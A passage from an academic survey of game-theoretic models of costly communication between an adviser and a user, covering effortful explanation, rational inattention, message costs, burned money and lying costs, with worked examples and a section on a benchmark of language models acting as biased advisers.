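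A numerical version of Suzuki's example shows why the adviser may still settle for less. There are two states and two equally likely contexts, and in each context a different state occurs 90% of the time. The user knows the context with probability 0.8. The adviser gets a payoff of 1 if the user takes the correct action. There is one short message, which doesn't reduce the adviser's payoff, and longer messages reduce it by 0.5.

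The adviser could use a precise code, in which the short message always means the first state and a long message always means the second. Each state occurs half the time, so the adviser's average effort is 0.25 and its payoff is 0.75. It could instead use the short message for "the usual state in this context" and long ones for exceptions, which reduces its average effort to 0.05. If the user has missed the context, she has to guess what the short message means and is wrong half the time. She therefore takes the wrong action in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9% of all cases. The adviser's payoff is 1 − 0.05 − 0.09 = 0.86, so it prefers the contextual code.

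The user suffers from the errors but saves no effort herself. If the decision matters much more to her than to the adviser, the contextual code can leave her much worse off. Suzuki considers letting her commit to an interpretation of each message by announcing it in advance.

Less shared context can mean fewer misunderstandings. In the example, the contextual code is better than the precise one only if the user knows the context with a probability above 0.56. If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the adviser would return to the precise code and the misunderstandings would disappear. Suzuki proves more generally that the efficient equilibrium that is best for the adviser contains no misunderstanding when context is shared poorly enough, or when all messages take the same effort. The risk is greatest when the adviser has good but imperfect grounds for thinking that the user knows the context,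 as when a teacher relies on an earlier part of the lecture that one student missed.

### Explaining and absorbing

In Suzuki's model, the user understands a precise message without effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, consider messages that take effort both to write clearly and to understand. Their example is a thirty-page proof of a new theorem. A reader who has only a minute, or who knows no mathematics, can only judge whether the author is likely to get proofs right. A trained reader with an afternoon and a well-written draft can check the argument. Whether the text is cheap talk or evidence therefore depends on how much effort the writer and the reader each make.

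In the model, the adviser recommends a project that is worth s to it if the user goes ahead. The project is worth r_H, a gain, to the user with probability α, and r_L, a loss, otherwise. α measures how well their interests agree. The adviser chooses an effort x and the user chooses an effort y, and neither observes the other's choice. With probability xy, the user understands the explanation and so learns whether the project is good for her.

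Suppose first that she goes ahead only if she understands the explanation and the project turns out to be good. The adviser's expected payoff is then xyαs minus the cost of x, and hers is xyαr_H minus the cost of y. Each player raises effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit:

marginal cost of x = yαs, and marginal cost of y = xαr_H.

Each player's effort appears in the other's benefit. A clear explanation is wasted on someone who isn't reading, and careful reading is wasted on an incomprehensible text. To see how strong this link can be, let the efforts cost kx³/3 and my³/3, an illustrative choice with marginal costs kx² and my². Multiplying the two conditions together gives

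xy = α²sr_H / (km).

If reading becomes twice as laborious (m doubles), the chance of understanding halves. The user's effort falls by 37%, and the adviser's falls by 21% even though explaining is no harder than before. There is also an equilibrium in which neither makes any effort, similar to a babbling equilibrium. If even the first bit of effort has a positive marginal cost, a small increase in difficulty can end communication abruptly.

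### When agreement stops the explanation

When their interests are closer, the adviser puts more effort into explaining and the user puts more into understanding, up to a point. Let s = r_H = k = m = 1 and r_L = −3. The project's average value to the user is α − 3(1 − α), which is positive only if α is above 0.75. Just below α = 0.75, both efforts are close to 0.75, the user understands 56% of the time, and her payoff after effort is 0.28.

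When α is just above 0.75, the user would go ahead with the project without understanding anything. An adviser that doesn't know whether the project suits her has nothing to gain from explaining, because understanding could only lead her to refuse. It makes no effort, so she has nothing to understand, and her payoff drops from 0.28 to about zero. Her payoff doesn't return to 0.28 until α reaches 0.82. The adviser's payoff jumps from 0.28 to 1.

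The drop occurs only when the user can follow a recommendation without understanding it, as an investor can when an analyst says "buy". A programmer learning from a mentor has to understand the content to use it, and in such cases Dewatripont and Tirole find that both players always gain when their interests become more aligned. The drop may also disappear if the adviser knows whether the project is good for the user. The user can then treat a missing explanation as a bad sign, which can force the adviser to explain, although an equilibrium without explanation still exists.

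The user can also learn about the adviser instead of the project. Dewatripont and Tirole call evidence of the adviser's expertise or honesty a *cue*, and assume that cues take less effort to convey than full explanations. A cue changes α, which changes the amount of explaining. Suppose α starts at 0.6 in the numerical example, so that the user understands 36% of the time. A cue that lowers α to 0.5 reduces this to 25%, because neither player now expects much from an explanation. A cue that raises α to 0.7 increases it to 49%. If a cue raises α to 0.8, the user accepts the recommendation without an explanation, so her chance of understanding falls to zero.

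A reputation for reliability can either support explanation or replace it. Dewatripont and Tirole cite social psychology experiments that found a similar pattern. People with a lot at stake respond mainly to the quality of the argument, while people with little at stake respond mainly to the source's expertise. When the stakes are moderate, favourable cues make people think harder about the argument.

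### Talking and listening as separate investments

In *Communication and Influence* (Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat, 2011), effort makes a message more precise instead of determining whether the listener understands it at all. The players are members of an organisation who each know their own circumstances and want to coordinate their actions. A message consists of the truth plus two independent errors. One error has a variance of 1/r, where r is the talker's investment, and the other has a variance of 1/p, where p is the listener's. The variances add up, so listening more carefully does not reduce the error caused by a careless explanation.

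How much each player invests depends on how much the noise hurts that player. Let b be the weight that the listener puts on the message when she acts. The noise costs her Db²(1/r + 1/p) and costs the talker db²(1/r + 1/p), where D and d measure how much each suffers from errors in her action. If both kinds of effort cost one unit per unit of precision, she chooses p to minimise Db²/p + p, which gives p = b√D. The talker similarly chooses r = b√d, so

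r/p = √(d/D).

If errors in the listener's action hurt the talker a quarter as much as they hurt the listener, the talker invests half as much as the listener does. Minimizing their combined losses, with b held fixed, would require 12% more listening and 124% more talking. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues prove that equilibrium investment is too low on both sides, and that the shortfall is proportionally greater in talking whenever errors hurt the talker less than the listener (d < D). The talker benefits from a better message only through the action, which the listener controls.

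Players in this model always put some weight on a message and never simply accept a recommendation, so explanation does not suddenly disappear as it does in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. This model also rules out lying, so it isolates a problem that honest advisers have too. The person who can make a message clear usually gains less from clarity than the person who has to read it.

### When leaving things out improves decisions

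A user who finds reading an effort also chooses which parts of an answer to attend to. Economists call her *rationally inattentive* if she weighs the effort of attention against its effect on her decision. Even a well-meaning adviser might then do better to leave some information out.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study an adviser who cares about the quality of the user's decision but not the effort it takes her. They find that full information is guaranteed to be best only if there are two possible states. With more states, the user can attend to the wrong distinctions, and the adviser may be able to redirect her by removing some of them. Chen, Lin and Huang likewise found that free advice could worsen decisions with three states but not with two.

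A second paper, *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), works out what information to remove in one case. A student sits an exam where each question's right answer is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). She can give any number between −1 and 1, and she loses the squared distance between her answer and the right one. The teacher decides what information to provide, and the student decides how much of it to take in. Taking it in requires attention, which lowers her payoff by κ times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after. Her beliefs are a list of three probabilities, one for each possible right answer.

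Telling "true" from "false" changes her answer by 2, while telling "true" from "uncertain" changes it by only 1. The squared distance between the beliefs is 2 in both cases, so a distinction is worth her attention if the squared change in her answer is at least 2κ. She will distinguish "true" from "false" at any κ up to 2, but "true" from "uncertain" only at κ up to 0.5.

Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ is 0.6. If the teacher provides everything, the student learns only whether each question leans true or false and never identifies the uncertain ones, so her average squared error is 0.222. Now suppose the teacher takes the questions whose answer is true or false and presents a random one in fifteen of them as uncertain. "Uncertain" then implies a less extreme belief, so it takes less attention to distinguish from "true", although the distinction changes her answer just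 as much. The student now pays full attention, and her error falls to 0.045.

The teacher has to simplify more as κ increases. When κ is 1, the best policy is to merge "uncertain" with either "true" or "false", which reduces the error from 0.222 to 0.167. When κ is above 2, no information is worth the student's attention.

Withholding detail can improve the student's decisions, but it cannot make her better off by her own measure, which also counts her effort of attention. When κ is 0.6, her error and effort add up to 0.356 with full information and 0.396 with the teacher's edited version. The total can't be lower with the edited version, because a student with full information can always choose to take in only what the edited version would have told her. Withholding detail is easiest to defend when other people depend on her decision, or when she underestimates what is at stake.

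Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, reach a similar conclusion with a different measure of effort. In their model, the user's effort is proportional to the mutual information between the message and what she perceives of it, so random detail in a message also takes effort to follow. She chooses between two options, such as buying a product or not. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that an adviser who shares her aims should give a plain recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full detail when it is not. Removing detail from the clear cases leads her to look harder at the doubtful ones and to be more attentive overall.

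The argument for withholding has two limits. Bloedel and Segal show that an adviser with the same aims as the user should disclose everything if she has a fixed amount of attention and chooses only how to divide it. Withholding also requires the adviser to commit to how it will communicate before it sees the facts. Otherwise it has an incentive to exaggerate, even though it shares her aims, and she cannot rely on anything more detailed than a recommendation for or against.

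### Long messages that hide what matters

An adviser whose interests differ from the user's can instead benefit from her mistakes. In Bloedel and Segal's model, a seller who only wants the user to buy does best with detailed messages that make her more likely to make a mistake. The seller cannot send pure noise, because a user who expects nothing useful will not read the message. When there are only two possible states, the seller even provides more information than it would to a fully attentive user, because it has to make the message worth the effort of reading.

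Dewatripont and Tirole describe a simpler way to hide something in a long message. A user has time to read one piece of information. With probability q, one piece is enough to show whether a project is good for her. Otherwise she needs two. The adviser knows how many pieces she needs and whether the project is good, and it wants her to go ahead even if the project is bad.

If the project is good and one piece is enough, the adviser sends one piece, and she understands it and goes ahead. If the project is bad, it sends two pieces even when one would do. She cannot finish reading, and she cannot accuse the adviser of padding, because some good projects really do need two pieces. She goes ahead after a two-piece message if

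α(1 − q)r_H + (1 − α)r_L ≥ 0.

When α = 0.9, q = 0.5, r_H = 1 and r_L = −3, the left side is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, so she goes ahead whichever message she receives. Her expected payoff is 0.6, the same as if she approved every project unread. If she had time for two pieces, she would reject the bad projects and her expected payoff would be 0.9.

The tactic relies on trust. With the same q, r_H and r_L, a user whose α is below about 0.86 does better by rejecting every two-piece message, including those about good projects. Requiring the adviser to disclose every relevant fact would not protect the more trusting user, because the two-piece message already contains the fact that would have changed her mind.

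## When the adviser pays for length

In Dewatripont and Tirole's example, the adviser hides a bad project behind a second piece of information, which it can add at no cost. In Hertel and Smith's model, longer messages cost the adviser more. Reading them costs the user nothing, so nothing deters her from consulting the adviser, and the adviser's cost affects her only through what it decides to say.

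### How the cost moves the cutoffs

The setting is again the tone of an email on a scale from 0 to 1. The players' losses are the same as with free talk, except that the adviser also pays for the message it sends. It chooses from a list of separate messages ordered by cost. The first is free, and each later one costs at least a fixed amount more than the one before it. In the simplest case the costs are 0, q, 2q, 3q and so on, where q is what the adviser pays per unit of message.

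Hertel and Smith consider an academic supervisor who wants a student's career to go well and knows a great deal that would help. Explaining more of it takes more words, so the supervisor leaves things out, even though supervisor and student agree completely about the goal.

In this model, the cost depends on which message the adviser sends, not on how precise its literal meaning is. If wider ranges cost less to state, the adviser could say that the right tone lies "between 0.3158 and 1". A user who understood this strategy would infer the exact state from the lower end.

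As with free talk, each message covers an interval of states. Suppose two neighbouring intervals meet at a cutoff t. The lower one has length L and its message costs the adviser q_L, while the upper one has length H and its message costs q_H. The user acts at the middle of whichever interval the message indicates, which is t − L/2 or t + H/2. When the state is exactly t, the adviser wants the action t + b, and it must be indifferent between the two messages:

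(L/2 + b)² + q_L = (H/2 − b)² + q_H.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

H² − L² = 4b(L + H) + 4(q_L − q_H).

If the messages cost the same, this reduces to H − L = 4b, the same rule as when messages are free. A cost difference shortens the interval of the costlier message.

The effect of cost is easiest to see when b is zero and only the last term remains. The more costly message must then cover the shorter interval, because at the cutoff the adviser will send it only if it brings the user's action closer to the true state. With one free message and one that costs 0.01, the squared lengths must differ by 0.04, so the free message covers 0.52 of the scale and the costly one 0.48.

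The adviser always uses the free message in some states. If it never did, the user would still have to choose an action in case she received that message. Whatever she chose, in at least one state the adviser would like that action at least as much as the one it usually gets, so it would do better to send the free message and avoid the cost.

### Why an aligned adviser stops short

When messages are free and the players want the same action, the adviser can reveal the state exactly. Any positive charge rules this out, because extra precision becomes less valuable as the intervals shrink. At the edge of an interval of length ℓ, the user's action is ℓ/2 away from the state and the adviser loses ℓ²/4. Once that loss is smaller than the cost of the next message on the list, the adviser would not send it even if it identified the state exactly.

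With costs of q, 2q, 3q and so on, it is possible to work out how many costly messages the adviser can use. At the highest workable charge, the interval of the most costly message has just shrunk to nothing. If there are k costly messages, the condition on squared lengths then makes the other intervals 2√q, 2√(2q) and so on, up to 2√(kq) for the free message. These lengths must add up to 1, so the limit is

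q = 1 / [2(1 + √2 + … + √k)]².

The limit on q is 0.25 for one costly message, about 0.043 for two, 0.0145 for three and 0.0066 for four. For longer lists, q has to fall by a factor of roughly eight before the adviser can use twice as many messages.

At q = 0.01 the adviser can therefore use the free message and three costly ones. Their intervals, from the free message to the most costly, have lengths of about 0.363, 0.303, 0.227 and 0.107. The user's expected loss is 0.0074, compared with zero if talk were free, and the adviser pays 0.0108 on average.

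These four intervals can appear in any of 24 orders along the scale, because with aligned interests only their lengths matter. There are also equilibria with fewer messages, including babbling. To choose among all these equilibria, Hertel and Smith adapt Chen, Kartik and Sobel's test and assume that a user who receives an unexpected message concludes that the state is 0. An adviser that knows the state is 0 can then get its ideal action by sending such a message, and it will do so if the message costs less than its current loss.

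At q = 0.01, the adviser in state 0 loses 0.25 under babbling and could remove that loss by sending a message that costs 0.01. With two messages in use, it loses 0.068 and the next message costs 0.02. With three, it loses 0.038 and the next costs 0.03. It gains by deviating in each case, so none of these equilibria survives. With four messages, it loses 0.033, less than the 0.04 a fifth would cost, so this equilibrium survives. Hertel and Smith prove that when interests are aligned, this assumption always selects the equilibria with the most messages.

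Even that equilibrium gives the user less detail than would be best for the two players together. Suppose the adviser has one free message and one that costs q. It sends the costly message in a fraction 1/2 − 2q of states, but minimising the two players' combined loss would require 1/2 − q. At q = 0.1, these fractions are 30% and 40%. The adviser sends the costly message too rarely because it weighs the cost against its own loss and ignores the user's equal loss. This is the opposite of the case where the user paid by the bit, in which an honest adviser wrote more than she wanted to buy.

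### A cost that offsets the bias

A charge can only reduce what an aligned adviser reveals. With a biased adviser, it can improve the advice. Suppose the adviser has a short message that is free and a long one that costs it q, and the long one means "high". The two intervals add up to 1, so the condition on their lengths simplifies to

t = 1/2 − 2(b − q).

The charge has the same effect on the cutoff as a bias in the opposite direction. The biased adviser says "high" too often, and charging for the word makes it more selective. This moves the cutoff towards the middle of the scale, where a two-way split is most informative.

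The next table shows the result for b = 0.2. Hertel and Smith give the cutoffs and the user's losses up to q = 0.02, and the remaining figures follow from the same formula. The adviser's total loss includes its communication cost, and the combined loss is that total plus the user's loss.

| Charge for "high" | Cutoff | User's loss | Adviser's average bill | Adviser's total loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
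| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0608 | 0 | 0.1008 | 0.1617 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0569 | 0.0088 | 0.1057 | 0.1627 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.0532 | 0.0172 | 0.1104 | 0.1637 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0433 | 0.0400 | 0.1233 | 0.1667 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0208 | 0.1000 | 0.1608 | 0.1817 |

At a charge of 0.02, the value of advice to the user rises from 0.0225 to 0.0301. The whole improvement comes from dividing the scale more evenly, since there are still two messages. When the charge equals the bias, the two cancel and the user learns exactly what an honest adviser with two messages would tell her. A higher charge moves the cutoff past the middle of the scale and her loss rises again, until at 0.45 the adviser stops sending the long message.

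Her loss of 0.0532 is slightly below 0.0533, the lowest that a neutral mediator could achieve with free messages. That limit comes from *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009). The paper's mediator improves on direct talk by adding noise. At b = 0.2, the adviser tells the mediator whether the state is above 0.2. If the state is above 0.2, the mediator recommends an action of 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16. Otherwise, it always recommends 0.2.

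The user has no reason to ignore these recommendations, because each one equals the average of the states in which the adviser gives it. The states above 0.2 average 0.6. The states below 0.2 average only 0.1, but the occasional high state mixed in with them raises the average to 0.2. The adviser has no reason to misreport either, because at the cutoff it wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.2 and 0.6.

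Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can do better than this, and that a scheme reaches the limit exactly when an adviser in state 0 gets the action it wants. They also prove that direct talk cannot reach the limit at this bias when the number of rounds is fixed, but they leave open whether an open-ended conversation could.

The costly message does better than noise. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only free messages. Both methods make saying "high" less attractive to the adviser when the state is low. Noise does this by sometimes giving the user the wrong recommendation, which harms her as well as the adviser, while the charge for a costly message falls only on the adviser.

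### Who pays for the improvement

The adviser also benefits from more accurate advice. At q = 0.02, its loss from the user's action falls by 0.0076, the same amount as hers. But it sends the long message 86% of the time, which adds an average of 0.0172 to its loss. This is more than the two gains combined, so the combined loss rises by 0.0020. With two messages, the combined loss always rises by q times the cutoff under free talk, or 0.1q here.

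Whether the charge of 0.0172 is a loss overall depends on what it consists of. Effort is used up, but a fee goes to somebody, and the total including that recipient improves by 0.0152. A length penalty that exists only in an AI system's training objective also uses up no resources, but it would have to affect the system's choice of messages as the charge does in the model.

The improvement also depends on the long message meaning "high". The model also allows the players to use the long message for "low" and the free one for "high". The cutoff is then 1/2 − 2(b + q), so the charge adds to the bias instead of offsetting it. At q = 0.02, the cutoff falls to 0.06 and the user's loss rises to 0.0692, which is worse than with free talk. The adviser's average charge is only 0.0012 because it rarely says "low".

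The assumption about unexpected messages cannot exclude this outcome, because the adviser uses both messages and so neither is unexpected. Before it learns the state, the adviser also has no reason to prefer either convention. Its expected total loss is 0.1104 under both, because its savings on messages are offset by losses from worse actions. The two losses are equal at any charge for which both conventions are possible.

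The user, by contrast, clearly prefers the long message to mean "high". If she could announce in advance how she will interpret each message, a case Suzuki considers, she would choose this convention. A charge on length therefore helps her when pushing her in the adviser's preferred direction takes more words than holding back. If a product recommendation is short and a warning is long, the same charge makes warnings rarer.

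A high charge creates a different risk, which is that babbling survives the assumption about unexpected messages. This happens once q reaches 1/4 − b, which is 0.05 here, and from that point the long message can no longer be used for "low". An adviser in state 0 then loses (1/2 − b)² by keeping quiet, which is no more than the b² + q they would lose by unexpectedly sending the long message. In Hertel and Smith's example with b = 0.245 and q = 0.01, babbling and an informative equilibrium with a cutoff of 0.03 both survive.

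The adviser stops gaining from communication at the same point, a charge of 0.05. When the long message means "high", its total loss at that charge is 0.1233, the same as under babbling. At higher charges, before learning the state, it would prefer that both players ignored messages. The user's best result, at a charge of 0.20, therefore requires the adviser to follow a convention that leaves it worse off than babbling.

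### Complexity and conflict

Advice can thus be incomplete because the adviser and the user want different things or because explaining takes effort. *Complexity versus conflict in communication* (Sobel, 2012) compares these causes. It lists four properties of free talk between players with different interests and shows that each has a counterpart in a model where both players must invest in their ability to write and interpret messages.

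In both models, communication can always fail and is never perfect, and there are several equilibria whenever communication is possible. The advice improves as the conflict shrinks in one model and as communication becomes less costly in the other.

Under the two-message formula, an aligned adviser whose payoff falls by 0.2 when it sends the long message, and which uses that message for "low", has a cutoff of 0.1. An adviser with a bias of 0.2 and no penalty for either message has the same cutoff, so the user's actions and her loss are also the same. If she knows only how often each message arrives and which states it covers, she cannot tell whether her adviser is biased or is penalized for sending the long message.

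The distinction matters if the user can change the adviser's costs. Lowering the aligned adviser's cost would improve its advice. Charging the biased adviser for saying "high" would also improve its advice, but charging the aligned adviser for saying "high" would not improve on free talk. Sobel compares conflict alone with complexity alone. When both are present, their effects can partly cancel, as in Hertel and Smith's example, so the user does not always gain from making communication less costly.

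### What people do when words cost money

Duffy, Hartwig and Smith (2013), in *Costly and discrete communication*, tested the aligned version of the model with 48 students at Rutgers University–Camden. The students played in pairs. In each period, the adviser saw a secret number from −3 to 3 and sent a message to the other player, who guessed the number. The adviser could send an empty message for free, "High" or "Low" for the price of one word, or an ordered pair of these words for twice the price.

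The user earned 100 points minus 25 times the squared error of her guess, with a minimum of zero. The adviser earned the same amount minus the cost of its message. The price per word was 10, 30, 50 or 96 points. Each pair played 15 periods at one price, then everyone changed partners, switched roles and faced a new price. Four rounds produced 1,440 observations per role. Payoffs were still improving in the first four periods of a round, so the main analysis excludes those periods and uses the remaining 1,056 observations per role.

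At a price of 10, the theory predicts a different message for each of the seven numbers. At 30 and 50, it predicts the empty message for three neighbouring numbers, "High" and "Low" for two numbers each, and no two-word messages. At 96, it predicts the empty message for five numbers. The table shows the results, with these predictions in brackets. The predictions assume that all seven numbers are equally common. The message shares come from adding up the researchers' published counts.

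| Price per word | Empty messages | Two-word messages | Adviser's points | User's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% (14%) | 53% (57%) | 67.1 (85.7) | 81.0 (100.0) |
| 30 | 19% (43%) | 42% (0%) | 47.2 (72.3) | 84.1 (89.4) |
| 50 | 29% (43%) | 22% (0%) | 29.6 (60.9) | 76.0 (89.4) |
| 96 | 42% (71%) | 21% (0%) | −6.1 (40.6) | 69.9 (68.0) |

Participants used fewer words as the price rose, as the theory predicts, but the changes did not always occur at the predicted prices. For example, the share of two-word messages halved between prices of 30 and 50, although the equilibrium is the same at both.

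At every price above 10, advisers also spent far more on words than the equilibrium amount. At a price of 96, they spent an average of 76 points per period, compared with a predicted 27, and ended up with a negative payoff. If they had always sent the empty message, they would have earned at least zero, and about 39 with a user who made the best guess. Advisers sent a two-word message in 55 of the 264 periods at this price, even though it cost 192 points and a perfect guess earned only 100.

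Duffy and colleagues call this overcommunication, and users benefited from it. At a price of 96, users earned slightly more than the equilibrium predicts, although the difference was not statistically significant. Advisers may have overcommunicated because they wanted to help. The researchers tried to discourage this by keeping partners anonymous and showing both players each other's points.

The everyday meanings of the words may also have contributed. Of those 55 messages, 34 were "Low Low" for −3 or "High High" for 3, the two cases where repeating a word seems the natural description.

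At a price of 10, advisers earned less than predicted because users misunderstood their messages. Overspending was not the cause, since advisers spent 13.9 points per period against a predicted 14.3. Over all 15 periods, users guessed exactly right in 44 of 51 cases when the number was 0, but in only 23 of 66 when it was 1. The empty message is an obvious label for 0, while advisers described 1 as "High", "Low", "High Low" or "Low High". In the theory, the players already share a code, but these pairs had to develop one during the round.

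### Language models with nothing to pay

People also overcommunicate when messages are free, according to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which leaves open whether language models do the same. The paper adds that human receivers may trust biased messages too much or discount good information too heavily. The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues provides evidence about advisers, from 39,569 messages that were free for the models to send.

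The next table compares the models' messages with the finest equilibrium. Information runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The last two columns show what the adviser would lose by following the equilibrium and by revealing the state to a user who corrects for the adviser's bias.

| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Adviser's loss, equilibrium | Adviser's loss, full revelation |
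|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at a bias of 0.12 they still revealed about 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. Instructions to maximise their own payoff had almost no effect compared with instructions to be honest.

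This differs from what the students did. Advisers in the experiment had no bias and lost points by saying too much. The models were biased, faced no charge for communicating, and did better when they were candid. Neither study charged a biased adviser, so neither tests whether charging an adviser for saying "high" improves its advice.

Ignorance of the rules does not explain the models' candour. When asked which action each player would prefer in a given state, the four reasoning models answered correctly 91% of the time and the others 65%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, and this hint increased the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

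The models that stated correct intervals may not have worked them out. In a control condition, the researchers told the models to expect two more intervals than the equilibrium has, which is impossible at each of these biases. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 had stated correct intervals in 65% to 80% of its messages after the accurate hint, but it did so in at most 2% after the false one and mostly followed the false number. It may have computed an equilibrium after the accurate hint, or it may have produced intervals to match whatever number it received.

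The first analysis of the hint experiment got these results badly wrong because the procedure that estimated the user's response read "Interval 7" as the number 7, on the same scale as a report of 0.51. It classified GPT-5.5 as using only two intervals at a bias of 0.01, although the model had named the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected the procedure and added a check that compares the text of each message directly with the equilibrium intervals, without any estimation. The figures on correct intervals come from that check.

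The losses in the table also indicate how large a charge would make full revelation unprofitable for the adviser when the user corrects for the bias. At a bias of 0.12, full revelation reduces the adviser's loss by 0.0352 compared with the two-interval equilibrium. If the equilibrium messages were free, the adviser would therefore do better to send an exact report at any charge below 0.0352. At a bias of 0.01 the limit is only 0.0033, because the seven-interval equilibrium already conveys most of the useful information.

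## Costs that make advice believable

In Hertel and Smith's model, the adviser pays for a message because that is the only way to send it. An adviser may also spend more than it has to in order to be believed. This extra spending convinces a rational user only if an adviser with different information would not have spent as much.

Suppose a message costs the adviser c more than the alternative and improves its payoff by g if the user believes it. The adviser sends the message whenever g is greater than c. If g and c are the same whatever the adviser knows, it sends the message either always or never, and the user learns nothing from the cost. The cost can therefore inform the user only if c or g varies with what the adviser knows.

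### What a strong letter proves

Immorlica and colleagues illustrate this with a professor (the adviser) who writes a recommendation letter for a student, and an employer (the user) who decides whether to hire the student. A strong letter takes the professor 4 units of effort. In the equilibrium where letters affect hiring, the professor always writes strong letters for strong students and does so half the time for typical students. The employer hires two thirds of the students with strong letters and none with weak letters, so a strong student gets the job with probability 2/3 and a typical student with probability 1/3.

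These figures imply that placing a typical student is worth 6 to the professor. At a hiring rate of 2/3, a strong letter for a typical student gains the professor 4 on average, which equals its cost. If the employer hired more often, the professor would write strong letters for every typical student, and the letters would carry no information. At a lower hiring rate, the professor would write none for typical students, and the employer would then want to hire everyone with a strong letter.

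Now suppose an AI system reduces the cost of a strong letter to 1. The hiring rate has to fall to 1/6, because 6 × 1/6 = 1. A strong student's chance of being hired drops to 1/6 and a typical student's to 1/12. The professor's expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3, even though writing has become easier. At any cost c below 6, the hiring rate is c/6 and the professor's payoff is proportional to c.

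Half of typical students still get strong letters, so the letters are as informative as before, but the employer acts on them less often. At either cost, the employer is indifferent about hiring after a strong letter, so the letters are worth nothing to them. The letters would be worth something to the employer if a strong one cost slightly more than 6, because no typical student would then get one. A professor who could prove that a letter was handwritten would also do better without the AI system.

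### Burned money

Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, let the adviser combine free messages with *burned money*, a visible expense that has no other use. Burning a given amount costs the adviser the same in every state, so it can make advice believable only if the adviser's gain from the user's response differs between states.

Such differences arise in the email example, again with a bias of 0.2. If the state is 0.3, raising the user's action from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the adviser's loss by 0.03. If the state is 0.4, the same change reduces it by 0.05. So an adviser who must burn an extra 0.04 to claim 0.4 instead of 0.3 will do so only when the claim is true.

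The same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbouring states. If claiming x requires the adviser to burn 2bx, or 0.4x here, its total loss in state ω is

(x − ω − b)² + 2bx,

which is smallest at x = ω. The adviser tells the truth in every state, and the user's loss falls from 0.0608 under free talk to zero.

The adviser burns 0.2 on average to reveal the state fully. Its total loss is 0.24, compared with 0.1008 in the two-interval equilibrium and 0.1233 under babbling. In every state, it loses at least 0.0175 more than in the two-interval equilibrium. The free-talk equilibria also remain available, because the user can ignore burned money just as she can ignore words. Full revelation is possible, but the adviser has no reason to prefer it. To get it, the user would probably have to commit in advance to disbelieving any claim made without burning the matching amount.

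Kartik (2006), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, describes a slightly less expensive arrangement. It keeps every interval of a free-talk equilibrium except the highest, where the adviser reveals each state by burning money. In the email example, the adviser says "low" for free when the state is below 0.1. At 0.1 it burns 0.0225, and the amount rises from there at a rate of 0.4 per unit of the state. The adviser burns 0.182 on average, and the user's loss is only 0.0001.

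Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that the players could add a revealing segment without giving up any of the free intervals. Kartik found that their proof left out how the user's actions change when the cutoffs move. The claim holds under a regularity condition, which the email example satisfies. Full revelation is an equilibrium even without that condition.

Kartik also proves that burning money cannot make free words informative where they would otherwise convey nothing, except in knife-edge cases. With a bias of 0.3, for example, the user can learn from how much the adviser burns, but the adviser's words add nothing to that. As the limit on how much the adviser can burn falls towards zero, every equilibrium approaches one of the free-talk equilibria. In the email example, full revelation requires an adviser who can burn up to 0.4.

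### When false claims cost more than true ones

A cost that depends on the truth achieves more with less waste. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the same author, considers an adviser whose payoff falls as its report moves further from what it knows. The cost may come from an audit that sometimes detects false reports, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying.

In the email example, let a report m in state ω cost the adviser k(m − ω)². With k = 1, a report of 0.59 costs 0.036 if the state is 0.4 and 0.152 if it is 0.2. The adviser still exaggerates, but how far it is willing to go depends on the truth. Wherever reports reveal the state, a slightly higher report must cost the adviser as much as it gains from the higher action:

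2k(m − ω) × (change in m per unit change in ω) = 2b.

An adviser in state 0 reports honestly, because advisers in other states would not want to be mistaken for one in state 0. The condition then determines the report in every other state. The user reads a report m as the state m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)), so she takes 0.59 to mean 0.4. If the adviser honestly reported 0.4, she would expect exaggeration and infer a state of 0.23. The adviser therefore bears the cost of exaggerating even though the user is not fooled.

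Advisers in high states have little room to exaggerate before they reach the top of the scale, so they pool on the highest report, while advisers in low states still separate. With k = 1, every adviser in a state above about 0.73 reports 1, and the user learns only that the state is in this range. The paper proves that full revelation is impossible at any k when honesty is always the least costly report.

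The table below applies the paper's equilibrium conditions to the email example with b = 0.2 and adds the burned-money equilibrium for comparison. The adviser's expense is the average cost of its false reports or the average amount it burns.

| Arrangement | States revealed exactly | User's loss | Adviser's expense | Adviser's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free talk | None | 0.0608 | 0 | 0.1008 |
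| Lying cost, k = 0.1 | Below 0.21 | 0.0413 | 0.0233 | 0.1046 |
| Lying cost, k = 1 | Below 0.73 | 0.0017 | 0.0294 | 0.0711 |
| Lying cost, k = 5 | Below 0.94 | below 0.0001 | 0.0076 | 0.0477 |
| Burned money | All | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2400 |

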